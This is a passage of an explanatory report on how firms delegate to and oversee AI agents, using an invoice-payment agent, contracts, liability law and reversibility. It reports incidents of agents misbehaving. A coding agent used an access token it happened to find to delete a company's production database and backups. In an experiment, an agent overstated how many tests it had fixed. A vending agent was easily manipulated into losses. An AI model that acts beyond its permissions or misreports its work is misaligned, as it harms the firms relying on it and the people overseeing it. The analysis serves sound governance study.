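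Sampling is more useful for finding out which errors the other two methods miss. In the clinical test, a random sample of 100 cases that Sonnet 5 handled alone would contain about 16 errors, enough to show an auditor that the threshold was too low. The sample must include actions that the pre-check approved or the agent was sure about, even though most of those reviews will find nothing wrong.

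## What does explicit delegation add, and what does it cost?

Many approval requests exist only because nobody decided beforehand what the agent may do on its own. Explicit delegation settles this before the agent starts, in a document that sets out the agent's task, its authority and limits, and what it must report.

### A delegation contract for the invoice agent

Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, divides such a document into four parts, ⟨T, A, W, C⟩. The task (T) includes what the agent should leave alone. The authority (A) covers what the agent may change or run and what it must never do. The work package (W) is the result and the evidence for it. The acceptance context (C) covers who reviews the work and by what criteria. In most delegations to agents, these parts are only implicit, spread over a prompt, access settings and the reviewers' habits.

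Schmalbach studies programming, but the same parts fit the invoice agent.

| Part | Terms | What enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pay correct invoices by their due date; do not add suppliers or negotiate prices | Access settings for adding suppliers; for the rest, only the model's instructions |
| Authority | Pay up to €5,000 per invoice, and only to accounts in the supplier file | The payment service, if staff have entered both limits there |
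| Authority | Stop and ask a clerk if the invoice and the order differ by more than 2 per cent, or if anything looks unusual | A program can compare the amounts; "unusual" depends on the model |
| Work package | For each payment, the invoice, the order, the delivery note, the result of the account check and any doubts | The payment service can refuse a payment with missing documents, but cannot make the agent report its doubts |
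| Acceptance context | A clerk checks every query and a random tenth of the other payments by the next working day; the finance manager answers for the contract | Ordinary supervision of staff |

Despite its name, this is not a legal agreement, because the agent cannot be a party to one. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) uses the same term for an internal record of what a firm has authorised. It adds three levels of autonomy, illustrated by an agent that answers customers' billing questions. At the lowest level, the agent drafts replies and a person sends them. At the middle level, it sends a standard answer itself if the account records match and no warning sign appears. At the highest level, it also closes a narrow class of routine cases without prior approval, but it is still not allowed to waive a fee.

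Holmström treats each step up in authority as a new decision, which good results at the level below do not justify by themselves. He bases this on an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which GPT-4 made management consultants faster and better at some tasks but less often correct at another. Authority can also grow without any decision. If the agent's draft appears next to a "send" button and managers reward speed, the clerk may soon send whatever the agent writes.

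### What a written contract changed in an experiment

Schmalbach tested whether writing out the terms makes a difference. He built a small web program of about 600 lines and prepared ten tasks, most with a planted fault or gap. In one, the program's check for expired logins mixed up seconds and milliseconds. In another, the setup instructions included a command that no longer existed. Coding agents based on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, worked on fresh copies of the program.

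Half of the main runs began with a request like one a competent colleague might write. The other half began with the same information set out as a contract, with permitted files and commands, required evidence and acceptance criteria. Each model did every task once in each condition, and Sonnet repeated them all, which gave 30 pairs. Four extra runs added a fixed report template, bringing the total to 64.

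Automatic checks hidden from the agents tested the results. When the task was to write new tests, for example, Schmalbach's system deliberately broke the program to see whether those tests would fail. Three instances of Sonnet 4.6 then scored the changes and the agent's report without knowing which condition the agent had worked under, producing 192 reviews in total. The final score was the median of the three.

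| Average per run | Ordinary request | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the hidden checks | 100% | 100% |
| Sufficient evidence (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Ambiguity (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 4.73 | 4.93 |
| Report gives reasons for each changed file | 7% | 93% |
| Report states known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Length of report | 769 characters | 1,661 characters |
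| Tokens used | 20,087 | 22,690 |
| Running time | 32.7 s | 45.2 s |
| Tool calls | 7.9 | 9.7 |

Runs with the contract were easier to review, but they used 13 per cent more tokens, took 38 per cent more time and made 23 per cent more tool calls. All runs were correct, with or without the contract. The evidence score rose in 22 pairs and fell in none. It rose by 1.00 for Haiku but only 0.75 for Sonnet, probably because Sonnet, the stronger model, already wrote better reports unprompted. The gain in confidence was small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers marked four contract runs down slightly for scope, apparently because the agents had written more tests than the task needed.

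A firm that wants agents to list the remaining risks and give the reviewer a checklist evidently has to ask for both. No agent in the 60 main runs provided either, but every agent provided both in the four runs with the template, which required them.

The higher evidence score partly results from the design, because the contract required the items that reviewers look for. The agents and reviewers were all Claude models, as was the assistant that ran the study, calculated the statistics and drafted the paper, so they may favour the same kind of report. The experiment also does not show that a written limit restrains an agent, because no agent in either condition touched a file outside its task, and all of them had the same basic restrictions, such as no network access.

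Schmalbach did not measure how long a review takes, which matters most for judging the burden on reviewers. The contract reports were about 890 characters (roughly 150 words) longer, which adds about 37 seconds of reading at 240 words a minute. In the earlier queueing example, 30 extra seconds per request were enough to overwhelm four reviewers. Good evidence may save more time than it takes to read, because reviewers no longer have to search for it, but this has not been tested with people.

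A fuller report can also be wrong. One agent given an ordinary request claimed to have fixed four failing login tests when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers missed the error. For the invoice agent, it would be safer if the payment service compared the account numbers and attached the result itself.

### How much oversight a task needs

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes matching oversight to the task. It lists eleven task characteristics, three of which bear most directly on oversight. Criticality is how much harm a failure would do, verifiability is how easily somebody can check the result, and reversibility is how far the effects can be undone. An agent can hold a standing permission for routine tasks that are low-criticality and reversible. For critical tasks, it should receive access only for the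 task in hand and, where appropriate, only after a person approves.

| Task in the invoice firm | Criticality | Verifiability | Reversibility | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a query to a supplier | Low | High | High until somebody sends it | Standing permission |
| Pay €80 to a listed account | Low | High | Moderate | Automatic check and sampling |
| Pay €48,000 to a new account | High | Moderate, after a call to the supplier | Low | A manager approves this payment only |
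| Judge whether advice was worth its fee | Moderate | Low | Low once the firm has paid | The employee who received the advice decides |

If nobody can check the result of a task, Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing the task until each part can be checked. This works for an invoice with 40 lines, because a program can compare each line with a delivery note, but not for the consultant's advice, which remains a matter of judgement however finely the firm divides it.

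Monitoring weakens when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the invoice agent asks a data company's agent to confirm a supplier's bank details, and that agent asks a third one at a credit agency. The firm has no agreement with the credit agency, and the data company may not want to reveal where it gets its information. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the data company's agent check the third agent's work and pass a signed summary up the chain. The firm then monitors only how well the data company monitors others. The signature shows who wrote the summary and that nobody has altered it, but the check behind it may still have been poor. If each of the three agents independently passes on correct information 95 per cent of the time, correct information reaches the firm only about 86 per cent of the time.

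A slightly misunderstood request may also pass through several agents unquestioned, because an agent usually carries out any instruction that breaks no firm rule. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want each agent to hand on only the permissions that the subtask needs. At set points, an agent would also have to accept liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the person at the top for fresh authority. Asking restores human control, but the agent must again wait for an answer.

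Explicit delegation creates overhead, which includes negotiating the terms, writing the contract and verifying the result, as well as the computing the delegating agent needs to manage the process. This overhead can exceed the value of a short, predictable task with little at stake, such as looking up one purchase order, and direct execution is then better. It can also make delegation uneconomic for very critical tasks, because strict monitoring may cost more than giving the work to a person.

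*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework but does not test it. Parts of the framework assume a market in which agents bid for tasks, deposit money as security and use cryptography to prove that they calculated correctly. A firm can sort its tasks by criticality, verifiability and reversibility without such a market, but the paper contains no evidence that firms that do so suffer fewer losses.

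### Why checking everything defeats the purpose

Economists studied these costs long before AI agents existed. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) takes up Ronald Coase's question of why firms make some things themselves and buy others. The answer depends on transaction costs, which are the costs of arranging an exchange, adapting it to new circumstances and settling disputes. People cannot foresee everything, so all complex contracts are incomplete. The gaps do most damage when something unexpected happens, the stakes are high and neither side can easily replace the other. A firm may then do better to bring the work in-house, where a manager can change the instructions or settle a dispute without going to court.

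Agent limits that are likely to change belong in the internal mandate and the payment settings. A finance director can lower the invoice agent's ceiling in the mandate within minutes, whereas changing the contract with the software vendor requires the vendor's consent.

Ideally, the firm would leave the agent alone and step in only when that improves the result. Williamson calls this selective intervention and explains why it fails when one company buys another. The new owner promises to interfere only when both sides gain, but it also controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself. The managers of the acquired business may neglect equipment they no longer own, and this neglect is discovered late and is hard to prove. An AI agent has no profits to defend, so much of this explanation does not apply. But the firm still has to put work into finding out when stepping in would help.

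Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, examine the cost of that knowledge. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can overrule any proposal, but one who knows too little about a proposal does best to accept it, as long as the subordinate's aims are close enough to the boss's own. The subordinate then has the real authority. In their model, a principal who keeps formal authority gains:

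gain = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

B is the profit from the option the principal would choose if fully informed. E is the chance that the principal becomes informed, and g(E) is the cost of the effort this takes. e is the chance that the agent finds out which options are good. The agent's preferred option brings the principal a share α of B on average, so α measures how closely their aims agree. Suppose B is €100, e is 90 per cent and α is 95 per cent.

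| Chance that the principal is informed | Gain from the principal's own choice | Gain from the agent's proposals | Total before the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €85.50 | €85.50 |
| 50% | €50 | €42.75 | €92.75 |
| 90% | €90 | €8.55 | €98.55 |
| 100% | €100 | €0 | €100 |

A principal who investigates everything keeps both kinds of authority, but the agent contributes nothing, because the principal would have found the best option anyway. Complete checking adds only €14.50 to what the agent achieves unchecked, so if checking costs €20 per decision, the principal would do better to approve everything unread. A clerk who repeats all the agent's work on every invoice is in a similar position, although the model is about choosing among unfamiliar projects, and the clerk usually knows what a correct payment looks like.

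Aghion and Tirole also give a reason to delegate that probably does not apply to software. People put more effort into a proposal if their boss is unlikely to overrule it. In their model, a firm should therefore give managers somewhat more subordinates than they can properly oversee, because an overloaded manager interferes less and the subordinates show more initiative. An invoice agent does not check account numbers more carefully when its supervisor is busy. Overloading the supervisor of AI agents reduces control without increasing initiative, which is a reason to assign fewer agents to each supervisor. Tomašev and colleagues add that the right number depends on the task and on how much the firm values reliability, but they give no figure for AI agents.

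Urgency also moves real authority to the agent. Aghion and Tirole show that the more urgent a decision is, the less a principal investigates and the more it approves without checking. Their alternative is contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal later reverses a decision only if the loss exceeds the cost of reversal. If recovering a payment takes €40 of staff time, the firm would let a €15 overpayment stand but pursue one of €4,800. Contingent delegation requires that the firm can reverse the agent's actions at a known cost.

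### Where the time goes

Neither Schmalbach nor Holmström measures how much staff time a delegation contract takes. The figures below are illustrative and assume a firm that receives 1,000 invoices a month and spends six minutes processing each by hand, or 100 hours a month.

| Cost | Assumption | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 36 hours, spread over a year | 3 |
| Updating | Four revisions a year, six hours each | 2 |
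| Producing evidence | The agent does it; the firm pays for computing | 0 |
| Escalation | The agent refers 80 of its 800 invoices to a clerk, 12 minutes each | 16 |
| Review | A tenth of the other 720, five minutes each | 6 |
| Work left undone | 200 invoices outside the agent's authority, six minutes each by hand | 20 |
| Total | | 47 |

The firm saves 53 hours a month. If a clerk reviewed all 720 payments instead of a tenth, review would take 60 hours and the total would rise to 101 hours, slightly more than without an agent. Reviewing a payment takes a minute less than processing an invoice by hand, but that saving is too small to offset the other work the agent adds.

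To draft a contract under Holmström's procedure, the manager responsible for the work proposes the use and owns the contract, technical staff test the agent, specialists in risk, law or security review the terms, and a senior manager approves the level of autonomy. The contract is due for an update after a new model version, a changed prompt or policy, a new connection to another system, or an incident. Drafting and updating take five hours a month regardless of the number of invoices, so the agent would save time overall only above about 86 invoices a month. Holmström does not require a full contract for occasional uses such as brainstorming or editing, provided that a person substantially reviews the result.

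The work left undone is the largest item in the table and the easiest to overlook, because staff carry on with those invoices as before. If the firm widened the agent's authority to cover half of the 200 invoices, it would save about seven more hours a month at the same rates of escalation and review. But the firm may have excluded those suppliers because their invoices are irregular, in which case more of them would come back to the clerk. If the firm logged the tasks the agent had to decline, it could see which limits lose it the most time.

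### Gaps in the mandate

The best argument for written terms is that agents lack the ways people have of reaching a shared understanding. A new clerk learns from colleagues that one supplier tends to send invoices twice, and can ask why a rule matters. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that an agent has not learned a profession this way, and that talking to it may not reliably correct its behaviour. The firm therefore has to state both its rules and their purposes, and revise them after inspecting the agent's work.

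Written terms also make it easier to establish who was responsible for a mistake. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* distinguishes failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the invoice firm, the manager may have forgotten to set a ceiling (specification), or a technician may have entered €50,000 instead of €5,000 (translation). Without a written ceiling, nobody could tell these two mistakes apart. The agent may also have ignored an instruction (compliance), or the clerk may have overlooked the error in the record (inspection).

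Some cases will fall outside the terms, however carefully the firm drafts them. Suppose its lawyers are in dispute with a supplier and want to withhold payment. The invoice, the order and the account number all match, so the agent pays. A clerk who had heard about the dispute would have waited. Williamson cites the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who saw a contract as a framework that gives only a rough indication of how the parties work together. A rough framework is often enough between people, because most do what they have promised and some do more. It is harder to predict what an agent will do in a case the terms don't cover.

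The firm can choose what the agent does in cases that the mandate does not mention. Requiring it to refer them all to a person makes these cases safer, but more work is escalated or left undone. Letting it do whatever the mandate does not forbid saves time until an unforeseen case turns out badly. The firm can also combine the two by letting the agent draft and look things up freely but requiring it to ask before making payments. Even that requirement would not have helped with the disputed invoice, because the agent detected nothing unusual in it, so somebody had to put a hold on the supplier's account.

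Written terms also need something to enforce them. For irreversible financial or legal actions, Holmström considers a delegation contract necessary but insufficient, and calls for further testing and formal controls. A firm can test which of its terms are enforced. If the contract caps payments at €5,000, for example, the firm can tell the agent to pay €5,001 in a test account and see whether the payment goes through.

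## What can a contract repair after the agent has acted?

If the payment service lets a wrong payment through, the firm has to rely on its contracts. A contract gives each side a reason to take care beforehand and determines who bears the loss afterwards, but it cannot stop the payment.

### What the vendor's contract covers

Suppose the firm rents its invoice agent from a vendor for $100,000 a year. These clauses matter most after a costly mistake:

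| Clause | What it might provide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of authority | The agent may pay only approved invoices up to $5,000 | A supplier who knew nothing of the limit can often still rely on what the agent did |
| Suspension right | The firm may switch the agent off at any time | Somebody has to notice the mistake first |
| Audit | The vendor keeps logs and hands them over on request | Logs help to explain a loss, not to reverse it |
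| Indemnity | The vendor pays for claims that outsiders bring against the firm | Many indemnities cover only intellectual property claims |
| Liability cap | The vendor pays at most one year's fees | The firm bears everything above that |
| Exclusion of indirect loss | The vendor does not pay for lost profits or lost data | An agent's mistakes often cause exactly these losses |

The suspension right comes closest to stopping an agent. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, a guide by an American law firm, describes "kill-switch" rights that let a customer suspend an agent immediately even if the vendor disagrees. Such a right spares the clerk the much longer delay of asking the vendor first, but the clerk would still need 35 seconds to halt a run of payments. The guide also describes terms that apply before any loss, such as shadow mode, in which the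 agent works alongside the existing process and its decisions have no effect until somebody has validated its performance.

Many customers have weaker terms than these. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), an article by another law firm, vendors typically supply software "as is", without promising that it is accurate or fit for purpose. The customer may then bear the whole loss even if it set the agent up correctly. Older contracts also include little on access to logs, overriding the agent in real time or the vendor's help with an investigation. Customers may be able to negotiate better terms for an expensive or custom-built agent, but often cannot for an off-the-shelf product. Both firms advise on such contracts, and neither gives figures for how common each term is.

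### A loss of $2 million

Suppose a fault in the vendor's software makes the agent pay hundreds of invoices into the wrong accounts. The firm cannot recover $900,000 of the payments and spends $200,000 on investigators and repairs to its records. It loses another $600,000 in profit because unpaid suppliers stop delivering, and owes its own customers $300,000 for late orders. Its losses total $2 million. The contract excludes lost profits and claims by third parties, which leaves $1.1 million to claim, but it caps the vendor's liability at $100,000.

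| Terms | Vendor pays | Firm bears |
|---|---|---|
| "As is", so the vendor has broken no promise | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Exclusions and a $100,000 cap | $100,000 | $1,900,000 |
| $100,000 cap only | $100,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Exclusions and a $1 million cap | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Exclusions only | $1,100,000 | $900,000 |
| Neither | $2,000,000 | $0 |

The firm recovers 5 per cent of its loss, before legal costs. Raising the cap from $100,000 to $1 million would bring in another $900,000 even with the exclusions in place, but removing the exclusions without raising the cap would bring in nothing more. English courts can refuse to apply an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but a firm can't plan on that.

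The vendor's liability cap depends on the fee, not on how much the agent can spend. If the cap is $100,000, a script that sends ten wrong $80 payments a second reaches it in 125 seconds. The vendor owes nothing under the contract for wrong payments after that.

### Trades at 250 times the market rate

A contract can also prevent a repair. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns a cryptocurrency exchange that reversed 13 automated trades without the right to do so. Quoine ran the exchange and also traded on it, using a program that read prices elsewhere and placed buy and sell orders. This program accounted for about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making, the steady supply of orders that lets others trade at any time.

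On 13 April 2017 the exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program with them. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Staff received no alert because that setting was off. Over the next six days its existing orders ran out. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the few orders left that two traders could no longer cover their ether loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

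The best price by then came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software quoted 10 bitcoins per ether whenever it found too few other orders to work from, although the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoins for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoins at the market rate. The exchange's software did not check whether the borrowers could pay, and sold around 3,000 bitcoins for one who had only 13.5. Quoine, which ran the exchange, cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The trades executed automatically around midnight, but somebody could have repaired the program at any time in the previous six days.

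Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine argued that this bound only users of its exchange, but the court held that it bound Quoine too. Quoine also relied on a risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that uploading the statement did not make it part of the contract, because users need a reasonable way of knowing that the terms have changed. In any case, the statement covered prices that differed from what a user had intended, whereas both programs had placed the orders they were designed to place. The court also refused to imply a right to reverse abnormal trades, because the express terms ruled it out.

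A platform that wants to reverse mistakes must give itself that power in its terms and tell its users beforehand. Stock exchanges had done both before they cancelled trades in 2010.

### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. But no person on either side knew about these trades when they took place.

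B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and its behaviour followed from what its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had written. The majority of the court therefore considered his knowledge from the time of programming until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the price of 10 bitcoins, and whether he was trying to exploit this. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. They added that the borrowers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades.

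Four of the five judges upheld B2C2's claim for breach of contract, but B2C2 did not get the bitcoins back. The trial judge had refused to order their return because their price had risen so much that returning them would cause Quoine substantial hardship. The judge had left damages to be decided later.

In dissent, Lord Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that traders who use them do not thereby accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He would have allowed the reversal because it harmed neither B2C2 nor any third party. The majority answered that the traders had chosen a system without human review and had not bargained for a right to review trades afterwards.

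The majority's approach is hard to apply to the invoice agent because a language model may respond differently to the same input, and no programmer decided that it should pay a particular account. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Lord Mance's test avoids this problem because it does not depend on what a programmer foresaw. But it works best for obvious errors. Anyone can see that a price is 250 times too high, whereas a consultant who is overpaid by 10 per cent may not notice.

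### Rules for errors and unexpected actions

Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers automated contracts. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did.

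Section 10 of the Act offers little help to a firm whose own agent makes an error. Nevada's version, *Effect of change or error* in the Nevada Revised Statutes, protects a natural person who makes an error when dealing with somebody else's program, if that program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The person must promptly notify the other side, return whatever they received and not have benefited from it. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 in a web shop with no confirmation page can therefore undo the order. The rule does not protect a firm whose agent orders 100 instead of 10, because no natural person made the error.

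Another rule in section 10 is more useful to firms. Arizona State Legislature's *Effect of change or error* applies it to errors in a transmission between the parties. If the two sides have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that side can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it. Suppose a firm and its supplier agree to send every quantity twice and compare the two figures. If an order for 10 arrives as 100 and the supplier skipped the comparison, the firm is not bound to take 100. The rule probably does not help if the agent wrote 100 both times. Section 10 leaves such cases to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake, which was also the main issue in Quoine.

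The UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL (2025), addresses an agent's own errors more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user cannot escape attribution merely because the result was unexpected. Article 8, which countries may leave out, then limits the consequences. The other party may not rely on the action if two conditions hold:

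- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it

A supplier that receives an order for 10,000 printer cartridges from an office of ten people could probably not enforce it under article 8. It could probably enforce a mistaken order for 40 instead of 20, because the order would not look wrong.

Article 8 might not have changed the result in Quoine. It applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and a court might treat the "irreversible" clause as such an agreement. UNCITRAL also decided not to set a rule for establishing what a party knows when nobody reviews its system's actions, and left the question to judges. The Model Law does not affect any claim the firm may have against its vendor.

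A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended this one to all states in December 2024. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws. It also notes that UNCITRAL's original model law on electronic commerce has reached over 100 jurisdictions.

### Payments with and without a way back

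Payment networks can return money without a court case because both banks have accepted the rules in advance. If the firm pays by card, its bank can dispute a charge, often within about 120 days, on grounds such as a duplicate charge, a wrong amount or goods that never arrived. The merchant can contest the dispute. These grounds don't cover every agent mistake. If the firm gave the agent its card details and the agent bought the wrong goods, the merchant can answer that the firm authorised the purchase and received what the agent ordered.

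An instant transfer carries no comparable right. In the euro area, the money must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, and transfers through FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service, are final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient usually has to agree. The firm can still sue a recipient who keeps a mistaken payment, if it can find them and they still have the money. Under EU law, a bank that pays into the account number it was given has generally met its obligation, even if the number was wrong. It then only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the payment.

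Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before a customer authorises a transfer. This could stop a payment to a stranger before the commit point. But business customers can opt out of the check when they submit many payments as one batch, and an invoice agent is likely to pay this way. A firm that opts out to save time should compare the names and accounts itself.

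### When compensation fails

A defendant cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects safety. Suppose the contract has no cap, but the vendor has only $500,000 in assets. Its software has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing the $2 million loss, and a safeguard costing $20,000 a year would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth buying because the expected loss is $40,000 a year. But the vendor can lose at most $500,000, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year and it saves money by not buying the safeguard. A $100,000 cap has the same effect even on a rich vendor, because it reduces the vendor's expected loss to $2,000 a year.

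A liability cap does not bind people outside the contract. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A firm in this position must compensate the outsider but can recover from its vendor only what their contract allows. Money may also be a poor substitute for what was lost, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a research archive.

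Claims also require proof. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is split among the several companies that develop and deploy an agent. They also recount a later trial of Anthropic's vending-machine agent at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where users could easily manipulate it and it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Anyone claiming for that loss would have to show how much the model, the surrounding software and the staff who talked to it had each contributed. Running the agent again might not show this, because it could respond differently. An audit clause should therefore require the vendor to keep the model version, the instructions and a record of every tool call. Without these records, the firm may struggle to recover even the $100,000.

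### Paying for faster controls

The best reply to these objections is that a contract can give somebody a reason to install a control that works in milliseconds. Under the $100,000 cap, the firm bears $1.9 million of the loss, or an expected $38,000 a year at a 2 per cent annual risk. If a spending limit in the payment service costs $20,000 a year and prevents the loss, the firm saves money by installing it. The cap thus gives the customer a much stronger incentive than the vendor to prevent losses. This makes sense for payment settings, which the customer controls, but not for faults in the model, which the customer cannot correct. The firm could negotiate a higher cap for those faults alone.

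A firm can see the benefit of a control in its insurance premium before anything goes wrong. An insurer might charge $50,000 a year to cover the firm's share of the loss if the agent has no spending limit, and $5,000 if it has one. The $45,000 saving would more than pay for the limit. But the insurer has to check that the limit works, because an insured firm otherwise has less reason to be careful. Shavell also found that parties with few assets have less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium pays for losses they would otherwise escape. Cover may also be harder to find, because Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026.

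Incentives also have no effect on a risk that nobody has considered. Knight Capital had to bear its own trading losses, a far stronger incentive than most vendors have, but its reviews had missed the malfunction that caused them. If an insurer had asked Knight to demonstrate its $2 million limit by blocking a test order, it would probably have discovered that the limit was not connected.

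## When can an agent's action be undone?

If a firm can undo a mistake, it needs neither a fast supervisor nor a claim for damages. But it can do so only if a copy of the earlier state survives and somebody restores it in time. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a small software company's database within seconds, and the company did not know at first whether any copy was left.

### The PocketOS deletion

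PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their business, and it kept its data with the cloud company Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, described how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production volume, the virtual disk that held the live database, and all the backups attached to it with one call to Railway. The deletion "took 9 seconds," Crane wrote, so the invoice clerk's 35-second check would have come too late.

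Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a password for programs, on the user's computer. It used the token to call the volumeDelete function. Railway's system handled this like a request from any other script and deleted the volume immediately. The customer would have had 48 hours to cancel a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but could not reverse one made through the programming interface (API), which the agent used.

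Deleting the volume also removed the backups from the customer's view, so they seemed to be gone. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered all of the customer's data, but does not say outright that the data came from these copies.

Railway recovered the deleted data within days, according to Crane's message of 27 April, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Earlier reports had described a permanent loss. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that months of customer data had been wiped out, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry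 in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". The lasting harm was the outage, which the OECD entry puts at 30 hours.

Railway then extended its 48-hour recovery window to volumes deleted through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288*. It also delays the deletion of backups and is reviewing how customers choose the permissions of their access tokens. With the 48-hour window, PocketOS could have restored the volume itself instead of depending on copies it did not control.

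### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by whether and how somebody can undo their effects.

| Class | Definition | General example | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | Nothing outside the agent changes | Read a file | Look up a purchase order |
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Create a file, then delete it | Mark an invoice as paid, then as open |
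| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but another action makes the result acceptable | Book a ticket, then cancel it for a fee | Overpay a regular supplier, who deducts the sum from the next bill |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Delete the only copy of some data | Send an instant transfer to a stranger who spends the money |

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", a word that usually describes an action that can be repeated without any further effect.

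An action's class determines the minimum cost of correcting it. An action with no effect costs nothing to undo, and a reversible one costs only as much as performing its inverse, which is usually little. A compensable action always costs something to correct, and an irreversible one cannot be put right at any acceptable cost. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only different tools or a different order of work can lower these costs, for example a cancel function or a plan that leaves irreversible steps until last. A better model cannot lower them once the agent has acted. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it gives a firm a practical way to examine an agent's tools before using them.

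They also define a reversibility ratio:

ρ = tools with no effect or a reversible effect ÷ all tools

If six of the invoice agent's eight tools are in the first two classes, ρ is 0.75. Zhai and colleagues infer that, on average, at least a quarter of the agent's actions will have unavoidable costs if they turn out to be wrong, but this holds only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. An agent that looks up nine documents for every payment takes such an action in only one call in ten. The ratio also treats a misdirected email and a €48,000 transfer as equal. A firm should therefore consider how often the agent uses each tool and how much harm one wrong call can do.

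Whether an action can be undone can also change with time and circumstances. A traveller may be able to cancel a hotel room free of charge until the day before arrival, but not at all afterwards. Whether a firm can reverse a payment depends largely on the payment network and the contracts behind it. A list of an agent's tools should therefore include the conditions and deadline for undoing each action.

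### Delaying the commit point

An undo repairs an action that has already taken effect, whereas a delay postpones the effect and so can prevent harm that nobody could undo later. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists deferring an action and rolling one back as separate interventions. For example, if an email program holds each message for 30 seconds and the user cancels one in that time, nobody else sees it. Once the message has gone out, the user can only send a correction.

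An approval gate holds an action until somebody responds, but a delayed action goes ahead when the time is up unless somebody stops it. With a delay, correct actions therefore take up no reviewer's time, but wrong ones also go through unless something prompts a person or a program to check. The hours before the bank's evening run, for example, are useful only if somebody compares the account numbers during them.

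Soft deletion, the method Railway uses, combines a delay with an undo. The system marks the data as deleted and usually hides it, but erases it only after a set period. If the application then stops working, its users will probably complain within minutes, while the data still exists. An email waiting in an outbox produces no such warning. Soft deletion therefore suits data in constant use better than an old archive, which nobody may look for until after it has been erased.

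The agent must not be able to skip the delay. If the same login also gives access to a "delete permanently" function, an agent trying to free up disk space may use it.

### Undoing several steps with a saga

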